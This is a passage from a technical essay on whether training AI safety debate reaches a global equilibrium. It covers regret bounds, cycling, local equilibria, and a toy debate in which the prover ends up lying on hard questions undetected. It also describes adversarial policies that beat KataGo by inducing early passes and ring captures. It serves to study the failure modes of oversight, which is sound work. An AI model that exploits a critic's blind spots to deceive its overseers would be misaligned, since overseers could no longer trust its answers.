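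In general, let the prover use policies A₁, …, A_T over T rounds while the critic uses B₁, …, B_T. Their average regrets are

r_P = max over A of (1/T) Σ V(A, B_t) − (1/T) Σ V(A_t, B_t),

r_C = (1/T) Σ V(A_t, B_t) − min over B of (1/T) Σ V(A_t, B).

The payoffs they actually received cancel when we add the two lines. Facing each of the critic's policies once gives the same average payoff as facing a critic B̄ that picks one of them at random for every debate. With Ā defined in the same way for the prover,

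r_P + r_C = max over A of V(A, B̄) − min over B of V(Ā, B).

The right-hand side is the duality gap of the averaged policies, so their slack is at most r_P + r_C. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that also covers some games with more than two players.

The gap is at least γΔ, so the prover's share of lies over the whole run is at most (r_P + r_C)/Δ. In the example, this bound is 0.02/0.2 = 10%, exactly how often the prover lied.

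Internal regret is the most a player could have gained by replacing one particular move with another wherever it occurred. In the vacation debate, Alice might have gained by saying "Bali" every time she said "Alaska" and keeping her other answers the same.

The link with correlated equilibrium appears if a mediator picks one of the T rounds at random and privately tells each player to repeat its move from that round. A player who always swaps one recommended move for another gains, on average, what it would have gained per round by making that swap throughout the run. If average internal regret is at most α, no such swap gains more than α on average. A rule that swaps many moves at once could gain more, up to the number of moves times α. Bounding average external regret by α gives the weaker guarantee that a player can't gain more than α on average by committing to one fixed move before hearing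 the recommendation. In a zero-sum game this weaker guarantee is enough, as the calculation above shows.

A debater can also have low internal regret without playing well. If it outputs random strings, it hardly ever repeats one, so replacing any single string with another barely changes its overall payoff, and its internal regret is close to zero.

### A game with 2¹⁷⁰⁰ moves

There are about 2¹⁷⁰⁰ possible statements of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) when each token comes from a vocabulary of about 130,000. Standard learning algorithms keep a score for every move, which is impossible when every possible statement is a move. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) look for algorithms whose computing time and regret grow only with the logarithm of N, the number of moves. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, a revised version of their paper on debate as a repeated game, represents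 the game as a matrix with a row for each of one player's statements and a column for each of the other's.

An AI system is modeled as an optimization oracle, which takes the opponent's past moves and returns the single reply that would have done best against all of them. A player that always makes this reply is predictable. In matching pennies, an opponent that knows the rule can win every round, although either always choosing heads or always choosing tails would have won the player at least half. The player could try to randomize, but the oracle gives it only one reply at a time, and the player can't search the rest of the matrix for alternatives. Hazan and Koren had already proved that, without further structure in the game, no efficient player with this oracle can avoid a regret of about √N, or 2⁸⁵⁰ here.

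A smooth oracle solves the problem by adding a separate random bonus to each move's total before picking the highest. Moves with similar totals then each have some chance of being picked, and these chances change only gradually from round to round, so an opponent can no longer predict the choice. This method, called Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, makes one oracle call per round and has an expected external regret of at most a constant times √(T ln N).

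The size of the bonuses explains this formula. For N = 2¹⁷⁰⁰, ln N is nearly 1,200. Over 12 million rounds with payoffs between 0 and 1, the theorem uses bonuses that average 100 points. The largest of 2¹⁷⁰⁰ such bonuses is about 120,000 points, so the oracle may pick a move whose total is roughly that far below the best, a loss of 0.01 per round.

The main theorem of Chen and colleagues gives a second algorithm that, with high probability, keeps both internal and external regret low. It needs much more computation, because each round takes more than T oracle calls. With 12 million rounds and a 1% chance of failure, that is about 250 million calls per round, ignoring constants. Debate is zero-sum, so the method that needs less computation is enough.

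In the matrix game, each debater chooses one statement from a fixed list. The number of possible policies that cover every question is far larger. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, which raises ln N to about 11 billion.

The oracle is the least realistic part of the model. To answer one call exactly, a developer would have to find the best reply to every policy the opponent has used so far. Trained systems may not find the best reply even to a single opponent. In a talk about Chen and colleagues' work, Hazan said the algorithm is not yet practical, but that its ideas about where to add randomness might improve debate.

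They tested this idea with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge, on 100 reading-comprehension questions. Only the debaters could see the passage. They added noise to the judge's probabilities before showing them to the debaters, had the debaters sample their statements more randomly, or did both. With both changes, the judge picked the right answer more often than in debates without added randomness (one-tailed p = 0.045). This is weak evidence, and since nobody trained the debaters between debates, it doesn't show whether repeated play approaches equilibrium.

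### How many rounds?

If average regret after T rounds is about √(ln N / T), reaching a slack of α takes about ln N / α² rounds. With ln N near 1,200, a slack of 0.01 takes 1,200/0.0001 = 12 million rounds. Five-level prover-estimator debate with ρ = 4 needs a slack of 2.4 in a million, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ rounds. If N counts the settings of a billion-weight network instead of statements, even a slack of 0.01 takes about 10¹⁴ rounds.

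These figures come from a worst-case bound, not a forecast. The bound has to hold even if an adversary chooses the payoffs, and it treats all statements as unrelated. A neural network that learns to rebut one statement usually gets better at rebutting paraphrases of it. If all 2¹⁷⁰⁰ statements fell into a million groups of equivalent statements, ln N would drop to about 14, and reaching a slack of 0.01 would take about 140,000 rounds.

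But a round in this theory also provides more information than a real debate does, because the oracle can work out how well every possible reply would have done. In a real debate, each debater gets one noisy payoff for what it actually said.

### The average policy and the latest one

Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors keep switching to whatever beats the opponent's current move. They go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Over a long run they play each move in a third of the rounds, which matches the equilibrium. But at any given time each player's policy is a single move, so an opponent who knows it wins every time.

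Gentler learning rules can cycle too. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies rules that favour moves with higher accumulated payoffs but penalise concentrating on too few moves. This family includes versions of gradient descent and of multiplicative weights, which raises a move's probability by a factor that depends on its payoff. When a zero-sum game has an equilibrium that uses every move, as matching pennies does, almost every path of play repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point. Average regret still falls in proportion to 1/t, so a developer who looked only at regret wouldn't notice the cycle.

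The proof covers infinitely small updates, where a quantity similar to the distance from equilibrium stays constant. With updates of ordinary size, multiplicative weights spirals away from equilibrium until each player nearly always makes a single move.

The lying game cycles in this way if careful checking lowers the critic's payoff by 0.001 per question. Adding that 0.001 to the prover's payoff would make the game zero-sum without changing what the prover prefers. At the equilibrium, 0.25% of answers are lies. Suppose play starts instead with 10% lies and a critic that is careful 90% of the time, and both players learn by multiplicative weights with tiny updates. Lies become extremely rare, and the critic's rate of careful checking falls from a peak of 92% to 8%. Lying then surges to 46% of questions before the checking rate recovers. Lies still average 0.25% over a full cycle.

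A developer who stops training at the wrong moment could therefore deploy a prover that lies almost half the time. Real training wouldn't follow this path exactly, because the lies become so rare that only noise or deliberate exploration could bring them back.

Averaging the network's weights over the run wouldn't produce the average policy. If one network always lies and another never does, a network with weights halfway between them won't necessarily lie half the time, and may not produce sensible text. The developer could save copies of the prover during training and pick one at random for each question, which gives the right average but requires storing many networks. Training a new network to imitate the mixture would save storage but add imitation errors, which would have to fit within a slack of a few millionths.

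### Updates that settle

Optimistic methods make the latest policy converge by having each player predict its next payoffs. Optimistic multiplicative weights counts the most recent payoffs twice and subtracts the extra copy a round later:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(η × (2 × latest payoff − previous payoff)),

where η is the step size. When payoffs are rising or falling steadily, this anticipates the change, and it acts like friction on the pendulum. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* proves that the method loses energy at every step, but very little when the players rarely use some of their moves. If the equilibrium gives its least likely move a probability δ, the number of rounds can grow exponentially with 1/δ. This is worrying for debate, where a good equilibrium makes lies rare.

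The same work gives a more favorable result about slack. In games with two moves per player, the smallest duality gap reached so far shrinks roughly as 1/√T, whatever the value of δ, even though in some games every policy stays far from the exact equilibrium for arbitrarily long. The bound on lying depends only on the duality gap. But a small gap at some point in training helps only if the developer can tell which saved policies had it.

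Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by having each player keep a private sequence of strategies and play the average of the sequence so far. Because the opponent does the same, the payoffs a player sees are also averages. The learning rule needs the payoffs against the opponent's newest private strategy. To recover them in round t, the player multiplies the average payoffs by t and subtracts the sum of the payoffs it recovered in earlier rounds. After T rounds, the players' current policies form an α-approximate equilibrium with α = (ln N₁ + ln N₂)/(ηT), where N₁ and N₂ are the players' numbers of moves and η can be as large as 1/2.

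The table applies several guarantees to a game with 2¹⁷⁰⁰ statements per player. It leaves out unknown constants and smaller factors, and the third row also leaves out the size of the game.

| Method and feedback | Policy covered | Slack after T rounds | Rounds for 0.01 | Rounds for 0.0000024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed leader, smooth oracle | Average | √(1,200/T) | 12 million | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
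| Running averages, payoffs of all statements known | Latest | 4,800/T | 480,000 | 2 billion |
| Best rate Cai and colleagues report for noisy payoffs | Latest | 1/T^(1/7) | 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10³⁹ |
| Running averages, only the payoff of the statement made known | Latest | (N/T)^(1/5) | Over 2¹⁷⁰⁰ | Over 2¹⁷⁰⁰ |

The second row assumes that each debater learns how all 2¹⁷⁰⁰ statements would have fared, so it is less encouraging than it looks. Debate training is closer to the last two rows, where the guarantees are useless at this scale. The running-average method also relies on payoffs being linear in the players' probabilities, and payoffs are not linear in network weights.

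Penalizing a policy for moving away from a reference policy, or anchor, can also stop the cycling. *NashDreamer* (2026) compares two methods that do this. Regularized Nash Dynamics adds the penalty to the rewards. Magnetic mirror descent adds it to the policy update, along with a second penalty for moving far from the previous policy. With a fixed anchor, magnetic mirror descent converges to a policy that is still exploitable, because the anchor keeps pulling it away from equilibrium.

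Reinforcement learning for language models often uses such a penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, the anchor. Against a fixed critic, the penalized optimum multiplies the anchor's odds of lying by e^(−c/s), where c is the reward lost per lie and s is the penalty's strength. Suppose the anchor lies on 10% of questions and s is 0.05. If each lie loses the prover 0.2, it lies on about 0.2% of questions. If each lie loses only 0.00024, the opening stake in five-level prover-estimator debate with ρ = 4, the prover still lies on about 10%. Reducing that to 1% would require lowering s to about 0.0001.

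The developer can weaken the penalty during training. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes how Ataraxos, a program for the board game Stratego, starts training with large updates and heavy regularization and ends with small updates and weak regularization. But according to *NashDreamer*, nobody has proved that magnetic mirror descent converges when its penalty weakens or its anchor moves.

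Most of this theory also depends on the game being zero-sum. A debate may stop being zero-sum if the developer adds separate rewards for brevity or style. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) studies one broader class of games and notes that researchers know much less about the latest policy outside two-player zero-sum games.

### Learning by position and from past opponents

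Counterfactual regret minimization, a standard method for poker, runs a small learning algorithm at each position in a long game and combines the regrets from all positions to bound the regret of the whole policy. It weights each position by how likely the opponent and chance are to lead there, assuming the player tries to reach it. A prover would therefore keep learning about lines of argument it currently avoids, but a critic would still learn little about lies that the prover never tells.

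*Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) gives the first proof that total regret under a version of this method can stay below a constant however long play continues. The slack of the average policy then falls in proportion to 1/T, and at least one of the individual policies has a slack of order 1/√T. Debate has far too many positions to give each its own learner, so a network would have to generalize between them, which the proof doesn't cover.

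Training against a population of opponents is another defence against cycling. In fictitious play, each player trains against the average of its opponent's past policies. In the double oracle method, each side keeps a growing collection of policies. The developer solves the small game between the two collections, trains a new best reply to each side's solution, and adds that reply to the opposing side's collection. A prover that returns to an old lie will still meet critics that can refute it.

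In practice, methods based on fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret may offer less than their theory suggests. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared deep-learning versions of them with generic policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded moves more likely. Over more than 7,000 training runs on five games where exploitability could be calculated exactly, the deep-learning versions did no better. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the policy-gradient methods needed proper tuning. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports superhuman play in a strategy game using policy gradients without a population of opponents. For debate, this suggests trying well-tuned self-play with regularization before building a large pool of opponents.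 But any game where exploitability can be calculated exactly is tiny compared with debate, and an opponent pool may still matter more when the skill of catching lies goes unused for long periods.

### More updates for the critic

Training can also avoid cycling and approach a Stackelberg equilibrium if the critic gets several updates for each of the prover's, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend. If the critic always gives its best reply, the prover's payoff depends only on its own policy and equals the lowest payoff any critic could force on it, so the prover has a fixed objective to improve. When the prover can mix policies freely, this objective is concave. It then has no lower peaks where training could get stuck, and suitably small steps lead towards the optimum without a lasting cycle.

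A simple model shows how many critic updates this might take. Suppose each prover update increases the critic's shortfall from its best reply by 0.001, and each critic update removes a tenth of whatever shortfall remains. With k critic updates per prover update, the shortfall settles at

0.001 × 0.9ᵏ / (1 − 0.9ᵏ).

The shortfall is 0.009 after one critic update and about 0.0005 after ten. Getting it below 0.0000024 takes 58 updates. Smaller prover updates would each require fewer critic updates, but the prover would need more of them to learn the same amount.

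The critic's extra updates help mainly when a lie reappears, because the critic can relearn the rebuttal before the prover has been rewarded many times for lying. In the sampling protocol of Li, Xun and colleagues, an ordinary program can play the critic. The prover then faces a fixed opponent, which removes this source of cycling.

Assuming that each update removes a tenth of the shortfall is optimistic, because progress usually slows near the end of training. If the critic reaches a policy that no small change to its weights can improve, more updates won't reduce the shortfall.

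## What if training stops at a merely local equilibrium?

Gradient training changes a debater's weights in small steps, each in a direction that raises its reward, and settles when no small step helps. But the bound on lying assumes that neither debater could gain more than the slack by any change of policy, however large. Training can settle even when a debater could gain far more than the slack by making a large change.

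### Why small steps can fail in a network

If the debaters can mix policies freely, any local equilibrium is also a global one. Suppose the prover would gain 0.5 by switching to policy A′. If it plays A′ in 1% of debates and its old policy in the rest, it gains 0.005, because average payoffs are linear in the probabilities. A prover that could gain from a large change could therefore also gain from a small one, so it would not be at a local equilibrium.

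In any convex-concave game, neither player's payoff has separate peaks as that player's own choice varies. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) proves that any interior point of such a game where both players' gradients are zero is a global equilibrium.

Payoffs don't have this shape as functions of network weights. Suppose a critic refutes a lie with probability w₁w₂, where the weight w₁ makes it notice the flaw and the weight w₂ makes it turn the flaw into an objection. The critic always refutes the lie with weights (1, 1), and also with (−1, −1), because the signs cancel. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the probability is zero. Changing one weight from there leaves it at zero, and raising both by 0.01 increases it by only 0.0001.

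Deep arguments also produce regions where the critic's reward is nearly flat. If a critic has to pick the faulty subclaim at each of five levels, and does so with probability b each time, it refutes the lie with probability b⁵. Raising b from 0.90 to 0.91 increases this probability by about 0.034, while raising b from 0.10 to 0.11 increases it by only 0.000006, so a weak critic gains almost nothing by improving slightly.

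### A debate that settles on lying

A toy debate with one weight per player shows where this can lead. The prover lies with probability a, the critic has skill b, and both numbers lie between 0 and 1. The prover's payoff is

V(a, b) = a(0.2 − s(b)),

where s(b) is how much the critic's objections cost a liar. It is zero up to b = 0.5 and then rises in a straight line to 1 at b = 1. Honesty always earns the prover 0. A lie earns 0.2 against an unskilled critic and −0.8 against a perfect one. In every global equilibrium the prover is honest and b is at least 0.6, the point where lying stops paying.

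Now suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2. The prover already always lies, and lying less would lower its payoff. The critic gains nothing by moving to 0.21 or 0.19, because s is flat there. Neither player can improve by a small change, so training stops. But the critic could raise its payoff from −0.2 to 0.8 by jumping to b = 1. The slack is therefore 1, and the bound on lying allows the prover to lie on every question.

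If both players follow their gradients at the same rate in tiny steps, the outcome depends on where they start.

| Starting point | Final prover | Final critic |
|---|---|---|
| Honest prover, b = 0.2 | Always lies | b = 0.2 |
| Prover that always lies, b = 0.2 | Always lies | b = 0.2 |
| Honest prover, b = 0.55 | Honest, after lies peak at 5% | b = 0.65 |
| Prover that always lies, b = 0.55 | Honest | b = 1 |

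The prover's initial honesty doesn't change the outcome. If the critic starts below 0.5, even an honest prover learns to lie, and the critic never learns to stop it. A dishonest prover facing a critic too weak to learn is a stable outcome of training.

Giving the critic more updates per prover update doesn't help, because its gradient is zero. Random errors in the reward might help. If they move b up or down by 0.01 at each update, the critic takes about 2,100 updates on average to get from 0.2 to 0.5, where it starts to learn. But noise can move a network with billions of weights in billions of other directions, and even a slight penalty for leaving the starting weights would pull the critic back.

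A real failure would probably be less obvious than a prover that always lies. Suppose 10% of questions are hard, and the critic has separate skills for easy and hard questions, starting at 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. Training then produces a prover that is honest on the easy questions and lies on all the hard ones. Both reward curves are flat, and most answers a person can check are correct.

### What kinds of local equilibrium are there?

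The point a = 1, b = 0.2 is a local Nash equilibrium. A pair of policies (A\*, B\*) has this property if, for some distance δ > 0,

V(A, B\*) ≤ V(A\*, B\*) ≤ V(A\*, B)

for all A within δ of A\* and all B within δ of B\*. Without the limit δ, this is the ordinary definition of a Nash equilibrium.

Some games have no local Nash equilibrium. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give the example of a payoff equal to sin(x + y), where at every point at least one player can gain by a small move. They argue that most uses of such games in machine learning are sequential anyway, with one player choosing first and the other replying. For these they define a local minimax point, the local counterpart of a Stackelberg equilibrium. With the prover going first, the condition is

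min over B′ within h(δ) of B\* of V(A, B′) ≤ V(A\*, B\*) ≤ V(A\*, B)

for all A and B within δ of A\* and B\*, and for every sufficiently small δ. The distance h(δ) that the critic may move in reply can be larger than δ, but it must shrink to zero as δ does.

At a local minimax point, the critic can't gain by a small change, and the prover can't gain by a small change once the critic has made its best small reply. One of Jin and colleagues' examples, with the signs changed so that the prover maximizes, has the payoff a² − 5ab + b², where the prover chooses any number a and the critic chooses any number b. At a = b = 0, the prover gains a² by moving if the critic doesn't move, so this isn't a local Nash equilibrium. But the critic's best reply is b = 2.5a, which leaves the prover with −5.25a², so the point is local minimax.

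Every local Nash equilibrium is also a local minimax point, so letting the prover go first doesn't remove the dishonest local equilibrium from the toy debate. A true Stackelberg prover would be honest, because lying at rate a earns −0.8a against the best possible critic. A local Stackelberg prover compares its options only against critics with b close to 0.2.

Jin and colleagues also work out where gradient descent-ascent, in which each player follows its own gradient, can converge. They make the second player's steps γ times as large as the first player's. For small steps, this is nearly the same as giving the critic γ updates for each of the prover's.

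| Type of point | Do gradient updates settle there? |
|---|---|
| Strict local Nash equilibrium | It is stable for every γ |
| Strict local minimax point | It is stable once γ is large enough, but may be unstable for smaller γ |
| Global Stackelberg equilibrium | It may not be a resting point at all |

"Strict" means that the payoffs curve enough at the point to show that it is a local minimax point. Strict local minimax points are the same as the differential Stackelberg equilibria in related work. For a fixed γ, the updates can also settle at points that are optimal in neither order of play. As γ grows without limit, the only stable points besides the strict local minimax points are ones where the critic's payoff is flat in some direction. This supports the advice to update the critic more often, but a larger γ only makes the resting points locally optimal.

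The last row of the table matters for honesty. In another of their examples, the first player's best choice is zero because the second player can punish moves to the right with one reply and moves to the left with a very different one. The gradient depends only on the second player's current reply, so the first player drifts in the direction that reply doesn't punish. Likewise, a prover might have reason to be honest only because a critic could attack either of two lies. If the trained critic has learned only one attack, gradient updates push the prover towards the other lie.

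Training would avoid these problems on the critic's side if the developer could find a critic within ε of the best reply before each prover update. Jin and colleagues prove that the prover then approaches a point where the gradient of its worst-case payoff is close to zero, up to an error that depends on ε. In the toy debate, this leads to honesty. But finding that critic requires searching far beyond the current weights, which gradient training fails to do.

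### How hard is it to find even a local equilibrium?

Training may not reach a local equilibrium either. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, study pairs of choices that neither player can improve by ε with a move of at most δ. The difficulty depends on how δ compares with two properties of the payoff, its steepest slope G and the fastest rate L at which its slope changes. Taking ε = 0.01 and G = L = 1 as an illustration:

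- If δ is below ε/G = 0.01, every pair qualifies, since no move that short can gain 0.01.
- If δ is below √(2ε/L), about 0.14, a qualifying pair always exists, but finding one can be very hard.
- If δ covers the whole range of choices, there may be no qualifying pair, and deciding whether there is one is NP-hard.

A global equilibrium can fail to exist, as with the payoff (x − y)². One player wants the two numbers to match and the other wants them to differ, so one of them can always do better by changing its number. Randomizing over strategies would solve this, but a developer normally deploys one network. A Stackelberg solution, by contrast, always exists when payoffs are continuous and the weights have fixed limits.

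For the middle case, Daskalakis and colleagues prove that the problem is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, because each amounts to following a path through an enormous graph from a known end to another end. The class includes finding Nash equilibria in general two-player games, and no one knows an efficient algorithm for all of it. They also prove that any method that can only query the game's payoffs and gradients may need exponentially many queries. Minimizing a single function to the same local standard takes a number of queries proportional to L/ε. Every step can then lower the same loss, whereas in a game one player's progress can undo the other's, and play may cycle.

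This proof did not cover debate because it needed coupled constraints, where one player's choice limits what the other may choose, and two debaters can set their weights independently. The case of independent choices stayed open until February 2026, when Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that it is PPAD-hard too. They build a game that encodes a circuit puzzle, in which the values at all the gates must be consistent. Every local equilibrium of the game solves either the puzzle or a second hard problem embedded in it.

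Three further results followed within the year:

- In May, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, showed that the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of weights, even for methods with unlimited computing power between queries.
- In June, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved PPAD-hardness for payoffs that are quadratic polynomials in which each variable appears in at most three terms.
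- In October, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, proved a hardness result for games with a single weight per player, as in the toy debate.

The October result concerns extreme precision, since it makes it unlikely that any algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the number of digits of accuracy. Kalavasis and colleagues show that for deterministic methods that see only payoffs and gradients, the number of queries must grow at least like 1/√ε. At an accuracy of ε = 0.0000024, this is about 650 queries, ignoring constants, which is a negligible number for a developer. The exponential growth with the number of weights is the more serious obstacle.

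These results all concern the worst case, and their hard games encode puzzles that we have no particular reason to expect in a debate. Finding the global minimum of an ordinary training loss is also intractable in the worst case, yet networks train well. But the results rule out a general theorem that gradient training of two networks efficiently reaches a local equilibrium, so an argument that debate training does so has to use some special feature of debate.

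One such feature would be a simple critic. If the critic's payoff is concave in its own weights, finding an appropriate local solution takes only polynomially many queries. If the critic is an ordinary program, as it can be in the sampling protocol of Li, Xun and colleagues, the prover faces a one-player problem, and reaching a point where its gradient is nearly zero takes at most about 1/ε² queries. The prover can still get stuck if its honest arguments win only above some level of skill, because a weak prover then gains nothing by becoming slightly better at them.

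### Games that are simple underneath

*Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2021) proves convergence to a global equilibrium for hidden convex-concave games, which are complicated in the weights but simple in the networks' outputs. Each player's weights pass through a smooth function, and the outputs of the two functions enter a convex-concave game. The goal is to reach weights whose outputs form an equilibrium of that inner game, so that neither player would gain by changing its outputs, however large the change.

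They prove that gradient descent-ascent with infinitely small steps gets there under three main assumptions:

- The inner game is strictly convex or strictly concave for at least one player. Without this, play can cycle, though a small penalty on large outputs restores convergence to a slightly different equilibrium.
- Each output has its own separate set of weights.
- The start is "safe", meaning that the path the weights follow contains the outputs needed at equilibrium, with no flat point in the way.

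The toy debate is close to such a game. Its outputs are the rate of lying and the penalty s, and the payoff is linear in each. If the critic could adjust s directly, it would immediately raise s from zero. But the starting point isn't safe, because changing b has no effect on s while b is below 0.5.

This also limits what a designer can fix by changing the rewards. The critic's gradient is the slope of the payoff with respect to s multiplied by the slope of s with respect to b. If the second slope is zero, the critic can't learn from any reward that depends only on s. It could still learn from a different kind of signal, such as examples of good objections to imitate before it can win with its own.

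Separate weights are also unrealistic for debate. Every weight in a language model can affect every output, and in self-play one model often plays both sides.

*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) drops the assumption that each output has its own weights and proves a result for actual networks. It lists AI safety debate among its motivating applications. The players are two-layer networks with random initial weights that take turns making gradient updates. If the networks are wide enough, they very probably reach an approximate Nash equilibrium with slack ε, and the number of updates grows only with log(1/ε). Tightening the slack from 0.01 to 0.0000024 would take less than three times as many updates.

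During training, networks can lose the ability to change some of their outputs, a problem known as rank collapse. Convergence then becomes extremely slow or fails. The difficulty for Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis was to show that networks that start without this problem don't develop it later. They prove that sufficiently wide networks stay close to their starting weights, where rank collapse doesn't occur.

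The required width grows with n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d is the size of each input. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 numbers per input, this comes to about a billion hidden units per player, ignoring constants. The inner game also needs a strongly convex term for each player, which debate payoffs don't naturally have. A developer could add one as a penalty, but that would shift the equilibrium. Making the penalty ten times weaker also multiplies the bound on the number of updates by 1,000.

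A language-model debater differs from these networks in depth and in starting from pretrained rather than random weights. The proof also requires that small weight changes can move the outputs in any direction, which takes at least as many weights as outputs. If the outputs are the probabilities of 2¹⁷⁰⁰ possible statements, no network is large enough. The theorem is evidence that neural games can be easier than the worst case, but it does not establish that debate is one of the easier games.

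### From "training has converged" to "the equilibrium is global"

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* requires more than a local equilibrium. Its first key claim is that training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium, and it divides this claim into three subclaims.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Some efficient pair of models is at an approximate global equilibrium | A proof about the protocol | The proof may allow an impractically large critic |
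| Training has converged to a local equilibrium | Diminishing returns from training, and outputs that look roughly reasonable | Small gains may be invisible, and lies on hard questions may look reasonable |
| This local equilibrium is approximately global | An efficient algorithm for games small enough to write out as tables | Debate is not such a game |

The toy debate satisfies the first two subclaims but fails the third. A global equilibrium exists at a = 0 and b = 1, and training converges, but to a different point. The version with easy and hard questions would even pass the check that outputs look reasonable.

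The argument therefore depends mostly on the third subclaim, which the safety case sketch supports in stages. First, training must be able to find a global equilibrium in a realistic time. Second, it must be likely to end there. The sketch lists a bad local minimum as one way for the second stage to fail and acknowledges that there is currently no good evidence that this won't happen. It puts more emphasis on the possibility that a model deliberately avoids exploring high-reward strategies, which no one yet knows how to rule out reliably.

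The sketch describes that ranking of the dangers as "mostly a hunch". The toy debate doesn't require the critic to deliberately avoid the better policy, and the critic would adopt that policy if training ever led to it.

In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on this approach, Pfau noted that proofs of efficient convergence exist for convex problems but usually don't cover today's models. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the institute's research agenda, lists two related open problems. One is whether learning theory can detect that a model is at a local minimum. The other is whether some critical learning rate guarantees that debate training converges to an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy. Changing the learning rate alone could not help the critic in the toy debate, because its gradient is zero and any learning rate would give an update of zero.

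There is some reason to expect better starting points in practice, because the sketch assumes that debate training begins with a pretrained model, which can already criticize many kinds of answers. For those kinds of answers, the critic probably starts on the part of the curve where improvement increases its reward. The risk is greatest on questions where neither the critic nor a human judge can yet recognize a good objection, which are also the questions for which developers most want debate.

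### Testing for a bad local equilibrium

Training the critic further against a frozen prover can reveal a bad local equilibrium, but only if the extra training finds a better critic. In the toy debate, a critic trained by gradient steps from b = 0.2 stays there, so a prover that lies on every question passes the test.

The search therefore has to include critics that differ greatly from the current one. If a new critic's skill is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, half the restarts land above 0.5 and quickly learn to punish the lies, so ten restarts almost certainly expose the prover. If only 5% of starting points lead to a critic that can learn, it takes 90 restarts to have a 99% chance of finding at least one. Each restart may be a long training run. A developer can also give the new critic more computing power or first train it on examples of good objections.

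A method that takes less compute is to sample many replies from the critic and score the best one. The safety case sketch suggests a version of this, in which the developer draws many samples from a trusted model to estimate how much reward further exploration could bring. If 1% of the critic's replies contain a winning objection, 300 samples have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one reply in a billion does, neither sampling nor ordinary training will find it.

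Pfau suggested perturbing the weights to test whether the model's performance is robust, perhaps with tools from singular learning theory, which studies the shape of the loss around a trained network. He added that researchers are still far from such results. The toy debate shows why the choice of perturbation matters. At b = 0.2, the dishonest equilibrium looks very robust because moving the critic's weight by up to 0.3 in either direction changes nothing. An honest equilibrium at b = 0.61 looks fragile because a shift of 0.02 makes lying profitable again.

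A developer can check for a merely local equilibrium by comparing independent training runs, without knowing where better policies are. By definition, any two α-approximate equilibria give the prover average payoffs within 2α of each other. In the toy debate, dishonest runs end with a payoff of 0.2 and honest ones with 0, so they can't both be approximate equilibria with α = 0.01. The developer can also swap opponents between runs. If a prover's payoff falls by more than α when it meets the critic from another run, training missed a better policy for its original critic. For example, the lying prover earns 0.2 against its own critic but −0.4 against a critic with b = 0.8.

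The comparison works only if some run escapes the bad equilibrium. Runs that start from the same pretrained model may all have critics with the same weakness, and the runs would then agree even though every prover lies. Developers can reduce this risk by varying the pretrained model, the order of the training questions and the examples the critic first learns from.

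## How well do trained debaters and self-play systems play in practice?

Researchers have thoroughly tested Go programs by training new opponents against frozen copies of them. They found that a superhuman program can lose almost every game to an opponent that human amateurs beat. Some experiments with trained debaters look more encouraging, but none has included a comparable search for an opponent that beats the debater.

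### A superhuman player that loses almost every game

KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program at the time of the experiments, learned by self-play, as debaters would. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat a frozen copy of it. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to later ones as it improved.

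Training the first adversary took 0.13% as much compute as training KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without lookahead search, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the team programmed KataGo not to pass prematurely, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained with about 14% of KataGo's training compute, led KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured it. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million search steps per move. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the group.

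These results give a rough lower bound on KataGo's slack. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, two copies of KataGo average 0 against each other. Replacing one copy with the adversary raises that side's average to 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946. The slack of the self-play pair is therefore at least 0.946, out of a possible 1.

KataGo's win rates against ordinary opponents did not reveal these weaknesses. It had been in public use since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. After they published the ring attack, people learned to use it too. One member of the team, a strong amateur, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

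### Three attempts at a defence

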